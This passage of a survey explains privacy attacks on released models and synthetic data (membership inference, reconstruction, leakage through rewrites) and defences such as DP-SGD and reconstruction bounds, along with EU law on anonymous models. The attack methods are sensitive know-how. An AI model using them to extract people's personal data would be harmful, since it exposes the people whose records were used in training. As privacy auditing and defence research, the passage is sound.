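A stronger attack trains another language model on the released text. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron, plus 3,000 invented emails repeated ten times each. They used this model to generate 100,000 synthetic emails. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the synthetic emails and measured how much this raised the probability it assigned to each invented email.

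This attack detected canaries much better than counting word pairs did. It also recovered some text. Given the first 50 tokens of an invented email, the attack model got the next ten right or nearly right more often for planted emails than for unplanted ones. Releasing the synthetic emails still leaked much less than releasing the fine-tuned model.

The published pseudocode, taken literally, adds the planted emails to the attack model's training data, which would make detecting them trivial. The main text describes training on synthetic emails alone, and the large gap between the two releases suggests that the pseudocode is wrong. The attack model also had the same base as the owner's model, which may have helped it, given Cloud and colleagues' theorem, so an attacker who has to guess the base might do worse.

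### Rewritten records and chance matches

Some owners use a language model to rewrite each private record instead of training a generator. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, tested both approaches without planting canaries. They randomly split each dataset in half, made synthetic data from one half, and searched it for rare details from each half. Details from the unused half, which they call phantom disclosures when they match, can match only by chance or because the language model had already learned them.

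Synthetic financial documents from a fine-tuned model contained 763 pieces of personal information that each belonged to only one real record. Of these, 492 matched records in the half used for training and 271 matched records in the other half. Since the halves were about the same size, roughly 271 of the 492 training matches would be expected even without training on those records. Training therefore explains about 220 matches, and counting all 763 would overstate the leak more than threefold.

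For the rewriting test, the researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to avoid copying exact sentences and to leave out personal information. In one dataset of postings, the rewrites still contained 121 unique pieces of personal information, 116 of them from the half of the records that had been rewritten. Much of the information leaked through the meaning of the rewrites rather than their wording. A comparison of numerical summaries of meaning ranked rewritten records above unused ones 93% of the time for *New York Times* comments and 86% for tweets. These figures cover only the most unusual records, which are probably the easiest to recognise.

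Text sampled from a fine-tuned model leaked less than rewritten records on two of the three datasets tested with both methods. For one set of invented biographies, matching rare strings of words scored 73% on the rewrites and 53% on the samples. For financial documents, the scores were almost equal, at 65% and 63%. A rewrite is meant to keep the meaning of one person's record, so it can retain much of that person's information even with the names removed and the wording changed.

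### Why distance is a poor privacy test

For synthetic tables, companies and researchers often use a cheaper check, called distance to closest record. It measures how far each synthetic row is from the nearest real row in the training set. Let $d_{5\%}(A)$ be the 5th percentile of these distances for the rows in a set $A$. The synthetic data pass if

$$d_{5\%}(\text{synthetic}) \ge d_{5\%}(\text{held-out real rows}).$$

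Synthetic data passes the distance to closest record (DCR) test if its closest rows are no closer to the training data than the closest rows from real people who weren't in that data. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) note in *The DCR Delusion* that the measure is especially popular in medical research.

They compared this test with membership inference on three datasets, using three older types of generator. In seven of the nine combinations of dataset and generator, every synthetic dataset passed this test and two more distance-based tests. They then attacked 100 unusual records in each combination. For the attack, they trained 1,000 generators, half of them with the target record, to learn how its presence changed the synthetic data. In most combinations, the attack detected a significant fraction of these records better than chance.

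The risk extended beyond records chosen for being unusual. Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 US census records used to train one generator. The attack scored at least 80% on 54 records and at least 60% on 200, compared with 50% for guessing. All the synthetic datasets had passed the distance tests.

The distance test can miss a leak. Only one person in the census dataset had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when the training data included that person, and in none when it didn't. It therefore reveals that the person was in the data, but not the rest of their record. The distance test didn't flag this because the synthetic rows with the value differed from the person's record in other ways and weren't even the closest rows to it.

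Newer diffusion models had the same problem. All 20 synthetic datasets from two such models passed the distance test. But for most of them, an attack using only the synthetic data identified more than 5% of the training records without misclassifying any of 200 non-members. With only 200 non-members, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

Distance also fails in principle, because a row can be far from the original and still reveal it. A generator that copied every row and added a million to each income could easily pass the test. Using a percentile also means that nearly 5% of the synthetic rows could be close copies of real ones if the rest were far enough away. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that the test can also raise false alarms when real records cluster together, since a synthetic row can then be close to a real person's record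 even if that person's data had no effect on it.

### Which releases leak most

These experiments measure different things, so they don't give a strict ranking. The table compares what leaked and what the attacker needed.

| Release | What leaked | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels for part of the private data (Behrens and Zdeborová) | Labels of other memorised examples, sometimes all of them | The other inputs and a suitable student network |
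| A student trained on non-private data (Jagielski and colleagues) | Membership | The candidate example, similar data and, for the stronger attack, the student's training set |
| Text from a fine-tuned model (Meeus and colleagues; Mitchell and colleagues) | Membership and some endings of repeated texts | The candidate text or its beginning, plus reference models or the base model |
| Rewritten records (Amin and colleagues) | Membership, personal details and reworded content | The candidate record to test membership, but nothing to read the content |
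| Synthetic tables (Yao and colleagues) | Membership, especially of unusual people | The full record, similar data and the type of generator |
| Number lists from a prompted model (Nief and colleagues) | A trait | A student from the same base model |

Wherever researchers compared the two directly, releasing the model leaked more training data than releasing its synthetic text. Among the other releases, soft labels for private examples leaked the most in controlled tests, but the teacher models in those tests had memorised random data. For documents about people, rewriting is the more immediate concern, because a reader may recognise someone from the rewritten text without running an attack.

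Most of the other attacks start with a complete candidate record. A former hospital patient is therefore at greater risk from someone who already has their file than from a stranger. Testing against an attacker who has the file is stricter than testing only whether a stranger could rebuild it.

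## What guarantees limit reconstruction?

A successful attack proves that a release leaks, but a failed one proves little, because someone may find a better attack later. Differential privacy limits every possible attack, even by someone who already has every training example except one. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ by one example, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

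$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including someone's record makes any result at most about 11% more likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, it can make a result almost 3,000 times as likely. The guarantee is "pure" if $\delta = 0$.

### Clipping and noise

The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified gradient descent. As Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe it, each step selects every training example with probability $q$ and computes a separate gradient for each one selected. It then shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds the gradients up, and adds random noise to every entry of the sum:

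$$g = \sum_{i\in B}\text{clip}_C\big(\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\big)+\text{noise},$$

where $B$ is the selected batch and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$. Clipping limits how far one example can move the weights, and the noise hides a movement of that size.

The guarantee weakens with every step. Suppose an example's clipped gradient had length $C$ and always pointed the same way. After $T$ steps, the example would have contributed about $qTC$ in that direction, while the noise there would have grown only to about $\sqrt{T}\sigma C$. The ratio of the two is $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, which also appears in a rough formula for the budget:

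$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

With $q = 0.01$, $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and 10,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ is about 3.4. Training for four times as long doubles $\varepsilon$. Developers use more precise calculations. If they run several private procedures on the same data, they have to count the privacy budget of each.

The guarantee covers one example at a time. If a person has three photographs in the training set, the factor for removing all three can be as large as $e^{3\varepsilon}$. The guarantee also doesn't prevent an attacker from learning facts about the dataset as a whole, such as its mix of topics.

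### Everything computed from a private model

Anything an owner or attacker computes from a private model has the same guarantee, provided the computation doesn't use the private data again. The computation could generate synthetic text, distil a dataset, label new examples or run a reconstruction attack. If it applies a function $f$ to the trained weights, the result falls in a set $S$ exactly when the weights fall in the set that $f$ maps into $S$, and the definition already limits the probability of that.

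An owner can easily lose the original guarantee by deleting synthetic records that are too close to real ones, because the choice of deletions depends on the real records. Nor does the guarantee cover distilled images that start from real photographs. The guarantee also depends on trusting whoever runs the training, since they see the data before any noise is added.

### From a privacy budget to a chance of reconstruction

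In 2022 Balle, Cherubin and Hayes turned the definition into a limit on reconstruction. The attacker knows every training example except one, $Z$, and has a prior describing what $Z$ might be. Let $\kappa$ be the highest chance of success for a fixed guess made without seeing the model. Success means an error of at most $r$, by whatever measure of error suits the case. Under pure differential privacy, every attack satisfies

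$$P\big[\text{error}(Z,\hat{Z})\le r\big]\le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\max_{z}\,P\big[\text{error}(Z,z)\le r\big],$$

where $\hat{Z}$ is the attacker's reconstruction.

If the owner had trained without $Z$, the weights would contain no information about it, and the attacker's chance of success would be at most $\kappa$. Training with $Z$ multiplies the probability of any outcome, including a successful reconstruction, by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the attacker's chance is at most $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$. A nonzero $\delta$ adds at most $\delta$ to this limit.

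If the best guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right and $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit on the probability of reconstruction is $2{,}981 \times 10^{-6}$, or about 0.3%. This limit applies to each person separately, so in a dataset of a million people who are all equally hard to guess, it would still allow about 3,000 successful reconstructions on average.

The weak point of this guarantee is $\kappa$, which depends on what the attacker knows. If every possible CIFAR-sized picture were equally likely, the limit on the probability of exact recovery would stay below one in a million up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 17,000. But attackers know what photographs look like, and may need only a small part of one, such as a car's licence plate, an example given by Hayes and colleagues. If the plate has four digits, a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ the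 limit is about 30%.

Another approach is to limit how accurate a reconstruction can be. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) proves a minimum average squared error, but only for attackers whose estimates are unbiased. The paper notes that real attackers are unlikely to meet this condition because they use priors, such as the smoothness of images. The minimum is also very small for large privacy budgets. According to Hayes and colleagues, it has the form $1/(4(e^{\varepsilon}-1))$, which at $\varepsilon = 8$ would allow a typical error of less than 1% of the pixel range.

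### Why a large budget can still block reconstruction

Hayes and colleagues obtained a tighter limit by working with the noise in DP-SGD directly instead of summarising it as one value of $\varepsilon$. If every example takes part in every step, their limit works out as

$$F\!\left(F^{-1}(\kappa)+\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $F(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The corresponding limit on the accuracy of membership inference, when members and non-members are equally likely, is $F(\sqrt{T}/2\sigma)$. The table applies these formulas with $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

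| What the attacker must determine | Chance by guessing | Limit at $\varepsilon = 4$ | Limit at $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a known example was in the training set | 50% | 68% | 84% |
| Which of ten candidates was in the training set | 10% | 36% | 76% |
| A four-digit number | 0.01% | 0.26% | 4.3% |
| A one-in-a-million secret | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 0.3% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$, an attacker might identify most training-set members correctly and still have almost no chance of recovering a hard-to-guess secret, because determining membership takes one bit of information, while choosing among a million possibilities takes about 20.

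If the animal-and-vehicle classifier were trained with $\sigma = 1$, the noise vector added at each step would be about 2,000 times as long as the largest contribution from any one image, because the noise is spread over 4 million weights. Someone who already has a candidate image can avoid most of this noise by computing the image's gradient and measuring the update only in that direction, where the noise is about the same size as the image's contribution. Reconstructing an image without a candidate is harder because the direction to measure is unknown.

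Hayes and colleagues tested their limit with an attack of this kind. They gave the attacker ten candidates, the noisy gradient from every step, and all the other training examples. The attack subtracted the known examples' gradients from each update, then picked the candidate whose gradient best matched the remainder. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was very close to the limit at budgets of 1, 10 and 100, so no attack with the same information could do much better.

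Attackers with less information did far worse. One attacker had every noisy gradient but otherwise knew only the range of pixel values. This attack began to produce good reconstructions at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000 for MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. Another attacker had only the final weights and failed at every reasonable privacy setting. These results concern particular attacks, so they are weaker evidence than the limits in the table.

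Two training runs with the same $\varepsilon$ can also carry different reconstruction risks. At $\varepsilon = 4$ with ten candidates, the limit on the attack's success rate was about 20% when each step used 1% of the examples, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each step used 99% of the examples, the limit was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. An owner who mainly wants to prevent reconstruction should therefore calculate that risk directly from the training settings.

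### What privacy costs in accuracy

Hayes and colleagues trained only the last layer of a classifier whose other layers were pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.9% at $\varepsilon = 1$, 89.1% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 91.3% at $\varepsilon = 100$, compared with 93.9% without differential privacy. Protecting against reconstruction alone can therefore reduce accuracy by only a few percentage points, while strong protection against membership inference reduced it by 32.

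Newer methods lose less accuracy at small privacy budgets. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD. According to *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026), fine-tuning a whole network pretrained on ImageNet has reached 94.7% at the same budget. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the ImageNet photographs, however, and a hospital may have no public dataset that resembles its own scans.

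Private distillation involves a larger tradeoff. The main methods build on distribution matching, but clip each real image's features and add noise to the average of those features, which the distilled images must match.

*Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation* (Zheng, Dasu and colleagues, 2025) saves privacy budget by separating measurement from optimisation. Its method, Dosser, stores 10,000 noisy measurements of the private data. It then adjusts the distilled images for 200,000 steps using only those measurements, so the optimisation uses no more of the privacy budget. With ten images per class and $\varepsilon = 1$, this change alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.7% to 47.7%. *DP-GENG* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first generates a large private synthetic dataset, then uses it to supply the starting images and to train the networks that extract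 features.

The table compares both methods with ordinary distribution matching.

| Dataset and method | Distilled images per class | Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 10$ | Distribution matching without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dosser | 10 | 50.6% | 58.0% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Dosser | 50 | 52.3% | 61.0% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DP-GENG | 50 | 55.9% | 65.5% | 63.0% |
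| CIFAR-100, DP-GENG | 10 | 21.1% | 27.9% | 29.7% |

Privacy may still have reduced accuracy, even though some of the private results beat the non-private ones. The private methods used image generators trained on public pictures, and distribution matching is no longer the best non-private method. On CIFAR-100, a newer one reached 48.7% accuracy with ten images per class, compared with 56.2% from training on the whole dataset.

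CIFAR-100 is harder to protect because it has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Each image therefore has ten times as much influence on its class average, so hiding it takes ten times as much noise.

Directly releasing a private generator's output worked much worse at this size. With ten CIFAR-10 images per class and $\varepsilon = 1$, the best of three generators gave 25.0% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for DP-GENG. Generators normally release far more images, but Zheng and colleagues cite one whose output was 20 times the size of the original dataset and still fell short of the real data. An owner who only needs to share a classifier would probably do better to train it privately and release it.

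Shi and colleagues also ran a membership attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It found 0.10% of members at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.14% at $\varepsilon = 10$, compared with 0.82% for distribution matching without privacy. They say this validates their privacy budget calculation, but a weak attack would also find few members if the calculation were wrong. The guarantee at $\varepsilon = 10$ would allow an ideal attack to find almost 14% of members, so only the proof can establish that the calculation is right.

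### Measures without a guarantee

Training on more data per weight makes it harder to recover a whole dataset, but a network can still memorise a few unusual examples. More data strengthens a formal guarantee when training also clips gradients and adds noise. With the same batch size and number of steps, using ten times as many examples divides the sampling probability $q$ by ten and, by the rough formula, the privacy budget too.

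Withholding the starting weights stops only the attacks that need them, and an owner who fine-tunes a public model can't withhold them. The secret shift proposed in *No Prior, No Leakage* works only if the attacker can't guess it.

Publishing hard labels instead of soft ones removes much of the information that let Behrens and Zdeborová's student models recover memorised answers. Hard labels can still depend on individual training examples, however, so the owner doesn't know how much still leaks. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* describes a noisy mechanism that puts a known limit on what each answer reveals about membership. The mechanism labelled 210,000 public images, and a student model trained on those labels reveals no more about the private data than the labels do. The labels were 58.7% correct, compared with 87.8% on CIFAR-10, because the public images came from a different source.

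### When the law treats a model as anonymous

EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so the owner of a model trained on personal data has a strong reason to claim that the model is anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out a test for such claims in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. For every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not.

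Authorities assess each model separately, considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the owner or anyone else. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the cost, the available technology and any additional information an attacker might hold. A model that anyone can download may need stronger evidence than one that only employees can use. The EDPB states that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the model was not designed to reproduce them. This description covers the attacks on weights described here.

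The test doesn't correspond to a particular $\varepsilon$, because a 0.3% chance of reconstruction might count as insignificant for one kind of record but not for another. The test also applies to every person, so a low average attack rate is not enough to pass it. The EDPB lists membership inference among the realistic risks too, so an $\varepsilon$ that prevents only reconstruction may be too large.

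The EDPB has since drafted broader rules, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and invited comments until 30 October 2026. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that under the draft the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify people. A synthetic patient dataset could then be anonymous for a software company but not for an insurer that holds the patients' files. This would help owners who share data with a few known recipients more than those who publish it for anyone to download.
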